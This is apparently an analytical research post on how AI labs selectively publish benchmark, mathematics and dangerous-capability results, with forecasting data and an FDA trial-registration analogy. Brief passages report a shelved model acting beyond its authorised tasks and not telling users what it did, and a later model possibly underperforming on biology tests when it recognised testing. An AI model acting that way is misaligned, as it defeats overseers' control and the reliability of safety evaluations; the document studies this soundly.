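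A lab can publish a model's results without releasing the model. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it posted proofs from a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5 was about to launch, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company did not plan to release a model with "IMO gold level of capability for many months". A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quoted his post and inferred that GPT-5 might be well behind what OpenAI had internally.

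The critic Gary Marcus asked how OpenAI's model differed from earlier ones, how much it cost per problem and what its training data looked like. OpenAI did not disclose those details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

OpenAI's research results in mathematics followed a similar pattern in 2026. In May it published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, found while testing an unreleased model. By 1 August it had published ten more results, this time from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. The ten proofs are therefore poor evidence of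 how often the model succeeded, although they are good evidence of what it could do at its best.

In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for nearly 90 years. Later that month it said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI didn't name these problems or say when it would publish the proofs, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim.

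OpenAI published the proofs on 6 October in 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This time OpenAI also disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, which was roughly 4,000 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

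If each family answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. This success rate is unreliable because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so correct answers to minor questions may be missing. Some of the published proofs may also be wrong.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power. OpenAI gave only an estimate of the computing power, and the model's name, the prompts and the release date remained unknown.

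A proof from a secret model is still better evidence than a benchmark score from one, because mathematicians can check the proof without the model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others the day after the release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a machine-checkable version in Lean. Each proof that survives checking shows something AI can do in mathematics, however many other attempts failed.

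In February, OpenAI had used a test that left less room for selection. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge written by outside experts. OpenAI couldn't choose problems that suited its model, although it could have published nothing if every attempt had failed.

Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances in mathematics, at least one of which came from an unreleased research version of a model.

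### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI held back both GPT-6.1 Astra and its scores. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release after internal safety tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done.

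Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* points out that outsiders also learned the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but not which two. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in some areas, apparently including slackening less on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from acting without permission.

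OpenAI disclosed the unfavourable results and kept the favourable ones private, the reverse of what labs usually do. But this is not a clear case of a lab hiding its strongest system, because without capability scores nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much better than GPT-6 Astra, or better at all on most benchmarks.

OpenAI scrapped a flagship update and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, "nearly two months" later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Someone who followed only the launch pages would have seen GPT-6 Astra in early September and then GPT-6.2 Astra, with no sign of the scrapped update between them.

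### How far ahead are the internal models?

There appears to be no systematic estimate of the lag between internal and public models. OpenAI's Noam Brown put the lag at "months" in the remark quoted earlier. He made an exception for the IMO result, which, as Willison recorded, relied on recent techniques and surprised many researchers inside OpenAI. By Brown's account, the public knew about as much as the company did about its strongest capabilities on the day that result was announced.

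OpenAI had published results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra at least 33 days before it began releasing the model on 3 September 2026. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gives 26 October as the date it received access to GPT-6.2 Astra (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026), which was 22 days before that model's release. OpenAI had each model for longer than these periods before release, since it had them before it showed anyone else.

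Holding back a result for even three weeks can matter. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, which used flaws in browser software, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If the version that outside testers received in October already performed about this well, anyone who assumed the public model was OpenAI's best would have underestimated the company's top score on that test by about 22 percentage points until the launch.

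Ho and colleagues' capability scale gives a rough idea of a typical gap. At the pace of progress they measured, a lag of a little over four months would equal the difference in capability between the best model and the tenth best. They measured that pace on models from 2025 and earlier, so it may be too slow for 2026.

### When the low score is the convenient one

Labs want high scores on mathematics and coding tests, but a high score can cost them money when the test measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches the next threshold, Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

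A low score is also easy to get by accident. A model's score depends on both its ability and how well the testers elicit it, so weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. A test can show that a model has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one, because better tools or more attempts might have brought the ability out. A claim that a model is safe needs an upper limit on its ability, but a test result is closer to a lower limit.

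A capable model can also fail every challenge by chance. GPT-6.2 Astra solved none of the 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets, when the security firm Irregular tested it. If these had been 15 independent attempts, a model with an 18% chance of success on each would still fail all of them 5% of the time. Fifteen failures therefore can't rule out a model that would succeed once in every six or seven attempts.

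Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not publish the results. Readers normally lower their estimate of a model's ability when a benchmark score is missing, but if a lab prefers to hide high scores on tests like these, they should raise it.

### Do the safety reports support their conclusions?

Outside critics argued in 2025 that labs mostly don't hold back their strongest results. One complaint was that companies published results without explaining why those results meant a model was safe. On one of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 scored so well that the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold and didn't explain what score would have put it above. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for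 comparison.

The other complaint was about elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but the two organisations' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

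When other researchers repeated one set of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. The critics accepted that the model was not dangerous, but argued that Meta's 5% result couldn't have shown this.

Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. If the score were a simple success rate, eight independent attempts would be enough to produce that increase. Scores based on several attempts, such as pass@k on a launch page, can make a product look better than it is. For a dangerous ability, however, they are often the fairer measure, because a person who means harm can also try again.

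These examples show that large errors have happened, but not that the typical report is wrong by as much, because the critics chose them for being bad. The critics acknowledged that companies disclose too little about elicitation for anyone to analyse it systematically. All the models involved are more than a year old.

### What the companies do now

Companies now give some outside testers versions of a model without its usual safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without biological safeguards, and found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in biological ability.

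The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model with its cyber safeguards off. The model got an encrypted administrator password from a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this task.

UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that AISI had expected AI models to fail the task for at least several months, and that it thinks the results understate what the models can do. But the test network was simpler than a real one and had no security staff watching for an attack.

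Outside testers don't always agree with the company. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reviews OpenAI's system card, the technical document published at launch. OpenAI's own high-level biology tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Two experts judged the model weak overall at coming up with threats.

One possible reason is that the model held back. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi suspects that this lowered its scores on the biology tests. If so, even a lab that tried hard to measure the ability would have underestimated it. But the evaluators also used different tests, which alone could explain the disagreement.

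Sequitur's result needs the same correction for luck as a best-of-ten score on a launch page, so it should not be taken as the floor just because it is the highest.

### A high rating against the company's convenience

OpenAI has also published dangerous-capability findings that made its work harder. In August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. IT Brief New Zealand called the disclosure a "rare view" of how the company applies its framework. OpenAI confirmed the rating in early September. According to OpenAI, the model could find new security flaws and work out how to attack protected systems without human help, given the right tools and access.

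The rating led to limits on who could use the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI first gave it to selected customers and that users on the free and cheapest plans got no access. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating and stricter limits, which OpenAI admits obstruct some legitimate security research and make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI.

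A high rating is stronger evidence than a low one when the company would prefer the low one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is at the Critical level. She believes the company would announce a Critical rating 70% of the time if the model were at that level and 2% of the time if it weren't. An announcement raises her estimate to 94%, while a lower rating reduces it only to 12%. If she thought the company would announce a Critical model 98% of the time, a lower rating would reduce her estimate to 1%.

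The 2% may be too low for cybersecurity, because a high rating can also help sell a model to security teams. In November OpenAI raised the rating of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, from High to Critical. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, OpenAI said at the same time that researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and it offered access to selected security teams.

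Restricting access to a model also affects how public test results should be interpreted. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer cyber and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has approved (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). An outsider who tests Fable 5.2 on security tasks measures the model and its safeguards together, so a low score may mean only that the model refused.

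## Have forecasts of published scores been too low?

If forecasters judge what AI systems can do and ignore how labs choose what to publish, published scores should tend to beat their forecasts. AI Digest, which writes explainers on AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute have collected forecasts that can be checked against later scores. AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks, while the forecasts of the experts the institute surveyed appear to have been far too low.

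### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores AI would reach by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research. The survey had 421 respondents, who could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was not inclined to expect slow progress.

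| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

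On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code the model starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's solution.

Epoch AI considered the median forecast accurate or fairly close on every benchmark except Cybench. At the time, it recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3%. A later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error on that benchmark.

Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast. If outcomes were equally likely to fall on either side, at least four of five would be above it 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that forecasts were too low. Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges did, but only 70% did for Cybench.

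The FrontierMath median was accurate partly because two errors cancelled. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith and colleagues note that this score was already higher than the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Epoch AI describes the median forecast from those who answered afterwards as about 10% too high. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 15 people answered the same question, and their median in early 2025 was 65.7% (Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024)).

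Some of the best forecasters also made forecasts that were too high. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before the o3 announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff member who came tenth did worst, relative to other respondents, on SWE-bench Verified, where he overestimated progress.

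### The two largest errors in opposite directions

Respondents' forecasts were furthest below the outcome on Cybench, partly because their starting figure was too low. AI Digest told them that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents forecast a rise of 27 points from 35%. If they had forecast the same rise from 45%, their forecast would have been 72%, and the error would have been 10 points instead of 20.

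Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected labs to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at cyberattacks attracts scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning lowered the median forecast. But Anthropic published the score that settled the question. Cotra notes that Anthropic had run only 39 of the 40 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32.

Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a High rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did report one. Epoch AI suspects that respondents again overestimated the company's reluctance to report, but thinks they mainly underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. A similar question about persuasion went unresolved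 because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Respondents had argued that labs work hard to improve their scores on it, and that Anthropic often puts it first in its announcements. Both points are true, but the median was 88%, and all models combined had solved only 87% of the tasks in Epoch AI's own runs. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score, 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5% (Lifland, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

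These two errors are roughly what selection would produce. Nearly every lab reported SWE-bench Verified, which left little room for selection, while reporting Cybench was more of a choice. But two benchmarks are far too few to establish a pattern, and the wrong starting figure accounts for about half of the Cybench error.

### Why questions about the best score miss most of the effect

All five questions asked for the best score by any system, so labs that hide weak results have almost no effect on the answer. If five labs score 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and only those above 60% publish, the best published score is 70%, the same as if all five had published.

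The survey was therefore a poor test of the problem Burnham described in his IMO forecast, which was about one system whose developer might not report a result.

It also matters who measured each outcome, because the survey accepted scores from both developers and outsiders. Anthropic measured the Cybench outcome, and Epoch AI measured the FrontierMath outcome. The RE-Bench outcome was Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI doesn't identify in its analysis who measured that score or the SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld scores.

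For FrontierMath, the source of the scores changed between the start and the end of the forecast. The 24% that respondents saw came from OpenAI's own test of o3, whereas Epoch AI's highest score for that model is about 18.7%. Someone who expected the best score to rise by 16 points from OpenAI's figure would have forecast 40% and looked almost perfect. The same expected rise from Epoch AI's figure would have given about 35%, which is too low.

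### The experts' forecast of 14%

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). In late 2025 it asked the panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming-contest problems that its makers keep updating. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model solved none of these problems without external tools.

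The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress and that the question will probably resolve at 33% or higher.

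The score behind this apparently large miss came from very few problems. A reader pointed out below the article that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each. GPT-5.2's score also came from an older set of problems, and models may do worse on newer ones. The article doesn't specify whether a developer's own score could settle the question.

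In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters and experts in the field also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress most.

### Other reasons for a low forecast

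Forecasts that were too low don't by themselves show selection, because forecasters may have underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI Digest's respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Labs' choice of benchmarks can't explain that error. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling a better figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

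A lab may also use more computing power or more attempts than forecasters had in mind. The survey's rules limited both. Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a betting market that used the same rules, allowed up to ten attempts at each task but no more computing power than a human's wages for the task would buy. For SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, the survey allowed only one attempt. A respondent who correctly predicted how often a model would solve Cybench tasks at the first attempt could still have given too low a forecast for a score based on ten attempts.

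Forecasters may also forget that a record is the best of many scores. Suppose a model has a 14% chance of solving each hard problem in LiveCodeBench Pro. It will solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten equally good models try, and their results are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one will do so. The experts could therefore have been right about every model's ability and still have seen a record of 33%. Real models tend to find the same problems hard, so the true effect is smaller, but it can occur even when labs publish every score.

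### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A better test would ask forecasters to predict two scores for the same named model on the same benchmark, one reported by its developer and one from an outside tester who always uses the same problems, harness and computing budget. The tester would have to run every model on a list fixed in advance and publish every result, including those for models whose developers report nothing.

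If e is the actual score minus the forecast, the quantity of interest for each model is:

$$d = e_{\text{developer}} - e_{\text{outside}}$$

Unexpectedly fast progress raises both scores by about the same amount, so it largely cancels out in d. Naming the model in advance removes the advantage of picking the highest score from many labs. Differences in harness and computing power would still affect d unless the developer used the outsider's settings or the outsider ran a second test with the developer's settings. Once the settings match, an average d well above zero would suggest that labs report lucky runs and that forecasters don't allow for them. If forecasters did allow for them, d would average zero even though the published scores were inflated.

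The outside scores alone could show whether labs hide weak results, which is a separate question. Suppose forecasters predict an average outside score of 60% for 100 models, and the models do average 60% in the outside test. Developers publish their own scores for only 60 of these models. Those 60 average 66% in the outside test, and the other 40 average 51%. The forecasts would be right on average for all 100 models but 6 points too low for the 60 with published scores, which is the error Burnham worried about.

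This would take many more questions than the AI Digest survey had. If d varied between models with a standard deviation of 8 points and the true average were 3 points, the test would need about 56 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Five benchmarks in a single year would not be enough, especially since one unexpectedly strong model can score above the forecasts on all of them.

### One model, two answers

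The closest existing comparison comes from FrontierMath questions on Manifold, a play-money betting site. One question, *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, could be resolved by any credible report, including a blog post. It resolved to "yes" on 31 January 2025, after OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini.

Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave a score of 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. A question that accepted only Epoch AI's results would have stayed open. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* used that rule, but it covered only the benchmark's hardest problems, so the two markets are not directly comparable.

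The 21-point difference for o3-mini is larger than any error the median respondent made on the survey's percentage-based benchmarks. Selection may not have caused it, because Epoch AI's possible explanations for the o3 gap also apply here. But a forecaster who predicted Epoch AI's result exactly would still have been off by 21 points on OpenAI's.

In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, bettors noticed the problem too. One argued that companies had too much incentive to inflate their scores for anyone to rely on them. Another was 95% sure that OpenAI's 32% was real, and thought it should count because a model with better software around it is still an AI system. They disagreed about what the question meant, and its author could have settled that in advance by specifying who would run the test and what software the model could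 use.

### A forecast that states its condition

An informal poll of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, avoided one of these ambiguities because its forecasts would be void unless METR reported a comparable number.

A condition like this can also change what people should forecast. METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR runs the tests itself, so a developer can't choose which of its own runs to report. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also forecast this measure (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

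However, METR can't measure very long horizons without longer tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours. She also thought there was about a 20% chance that the horizon would be too long for METR to measure accurately. If METR reported no comparable number in those cases, her median for the remaining cases would be about 21 hours. METR is least able to report a number for the strongest models, so the condition that it reports one calls for a lower forecast, not a higher one as Burnham's condition did.

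## What would labs have to disclose for outsiders to correct the bias?

Outsiders have to guess how selectively labs publish, because they don't see the results that labs leave out. Doctors had the same problem with drug trials until researchers compared medical journals with the US drug regulator's files, which include unpublished trials.

### What researchers found in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must state in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it must report the results it got with those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse.

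*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 antidepressants with journal articles. The records covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers found no publication for 23 of the trials, or 31%.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
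|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

We can calculate the publication rule from both sets of results instead of guessing it. Journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others. These rates are close to the 95% and 40% invented for the AlphaProof example, but only by coincidence. If the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, selection alone would have raised the share of positive trials from 51% to 73%.

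The rest of the rise, from 73% to 94%, came from the 11 trials that journals presented as positive and the FDA did not. Nine of those articles left out the planned main result, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result. Exposing these 11 required the plans written in advance, whereas a list of trials would have been enough to expose the 23 missing ones. A lab does something similar if it plans to report the average of five runs and then reports the best one.

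Selection exaggerated the drugs' benefit, but they still beat placebo when all the FDA's trials were counted. Turner and colleagues found an average difference of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 across all the FDA's trials. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the weak results or journal editors had rejected them. A lab's launch page has no outside editor, so the lab alone is responsible for any results missing from it.

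The FDA's files were not easy to get. For the eight older drugs, the team relied on colleagues who had requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. New rules required trials to be registered from 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, then examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). They had exaggerated the benefit by half as much as they did for the older drugs.

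Their list of trials shows that journals accurately reported six of the eight negative trials with a number in a public registry, and one of the seven without. This fits the idea that public registration discourages selection, but 15 trials is a very small sample. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, which may explain some of the improvement.

### What readers of a launch page lack

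The AI equivalent of the FDA's files would be a list of every test a lab began, the number of runs and variants, the settings, and a commitment to publish made before anyone knew the result. Each would replace a guess in the earlier calculations.

| What the lab discloses | Quantity it supplies | Effect on an earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests begun | q, the probability that an unpublished score exists | The estimate for Heron's missing score changes from 57% to 45% if the lab ran the test, or to 60% if it didn't |
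| Runs of each test | N in the best-of-N formula | Heron's 72% implies an ability of 69.6% if it came from one run and 65.4% if it was the best of ten |
| Variants and their scores | M, the number of variants, and τ, how much they really differ | Readers can separate luck from real improvement |
| Settings and harness | How much of a gap in a rerun the settings could explain | A 4-point drop is good evidence of hidden runs only if both testers used the same harness |
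| A commitment to publish | The ratio of the two publication rates, which becomes 1 | The 70% forecast for AlphaProof needs no correction |

The list has to cover every test the lab began, including any it didn't finish. Otherwise a lab could stop a run when the early answers looked bad and truthfully say that it had never completed the test. Arena still lets companies withdraw unreleased models partway through testing.

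Outsiders can correct the bias more precisely if a lab publishes every score than if it publishes only the best score and the number of runs. If Heron's lab reports 72% and says it was the best of ten runs, the estimate is 65.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the lab reports all ten scores and they average 66%, the estimate is 65.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

None of this takes much extra work for a lab that keeps test logs, but the commercial cost is larger. Suppose Heron's lab reports its average of 66%, while a rival with an equally good model reports the best of ten runs, 72%. Buyers who take both numbers at face value will choose the rival, so neither lab has much reason to disclose first.

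Labs may also object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. Disclosing the number of runs would reveal little about how a lab built its model, but a detailed description of its harness could help competitors, and a list of planned tests could alert them to an unannounced product. The lab could keep its plan secret at first by publishing only a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the text. When the lab later released the plan, anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. The lab would also have to release every plan by a fixed date. Otherwise, it could register twenty plans and release only the ones that produced good results.

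In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks for an "audit trail" for the benchmark itself. It would explain how people checked the tasks, what unstated requirements the tests impose, and how the benchmark's makers limited leaks into training data. Readers would still need to know how many attempts a lab had made. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to labs' private benchmarks, which outsiders have no other way to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a coding test called Expert-SWE (Internal) and disclosed nothing about its contents.

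### A mathematics benchmark with a denominator

OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026 without a count of failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, and calls for "a pre-committed open-problem set where every failure counts".

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September, comes close to that. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 difficult and interesting ones, all unsolved in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions without a count of failures "a numerator without a denominator". They quote a lecture in which Terence Tao made the same complaint about AI results in mathematics.

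Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none.

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and reported them separately. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. It solved two of the five in all ten attempts at them, and the other three in four of ten attempts. It failed all 172 attempts at 56 other problems.

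Astra could solve two of the problems reliably and a few others sometimes, while most were beyond it at these budgets, so the 3% doesn't mean it had a small chance on every problem. A reader who knew about the five solutions but not the failures couldn't tell this.

The fixed budget also determined whether a third result counted. OpenAI had not announced Astra's prices at the time of the test, so Epoch AI charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half the real ones. During the run, Astra disproved a third conjecture, posed by Erdős in 1931, but at the real prices this cost $405, which was over the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore left it out of the score. Without a limit set in advance, they could have justified either score. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because Astra could see how much of its budget remained, and that figure was based on the wrong prices.

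The 3% is still not an upper limit on what AI can do. The Lean requirement adds a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier OpenAI result with an 18-page written proof and a Lean version of 1.2 million lines. By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The page lists official runs separately from other solutions, so the later successes don't change Astra's score.

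### How much labs report about dangerous abilities

The most detailed proposal for AI test reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

Several of the 28 criteria would help a reader correct for selection. A report should include the exact model version, the number of runs, the active safeguards and a detailed description of the elicitation. It should also state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, and whether the lab registered this in advance. But none of the criteria includes a list of tests that the lab ran and left out of the report.

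In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most of the tests, two analysts worked independently, and then the group settled their disagreements. The group then invited each company to object.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
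| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The three labs' reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight, when each criterion is judged by the best example from any report. The reports had different gaps. On a virology test that all three used, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

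No report met the other seven criteria. The missing items included a sample question, full details of the elicitation and a statement of what result would have disproved the conclusion. Readers need the elicitation details to judge whether a low score means that a model is safe. Without a stated threshold, a lab can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score.

The virology test shows how much question format can affect scores. OpenAI asked for one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. OpenAI disclosed the format in its report but did not explain how it might have affected the scores. When SecureBio used a harder version that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI may not have known of the harder version, since SecureBio recommended it only after the o3 report came out.

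These reports are old, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time. The typical report from 2025 was probably worse.

A lab has good reason to withhold some of this information, because a sample question about weapons could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the lab give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This could also work for trade secrets, since an outside auditor could confirm that a score came from the only run of a test without revealing the harness.

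### What the rules require

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points to the code's appendix on safety testing, which requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility. A lab could meet all three conditions in every test and still choose which scores to put on its launch page. Under the code, companies send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

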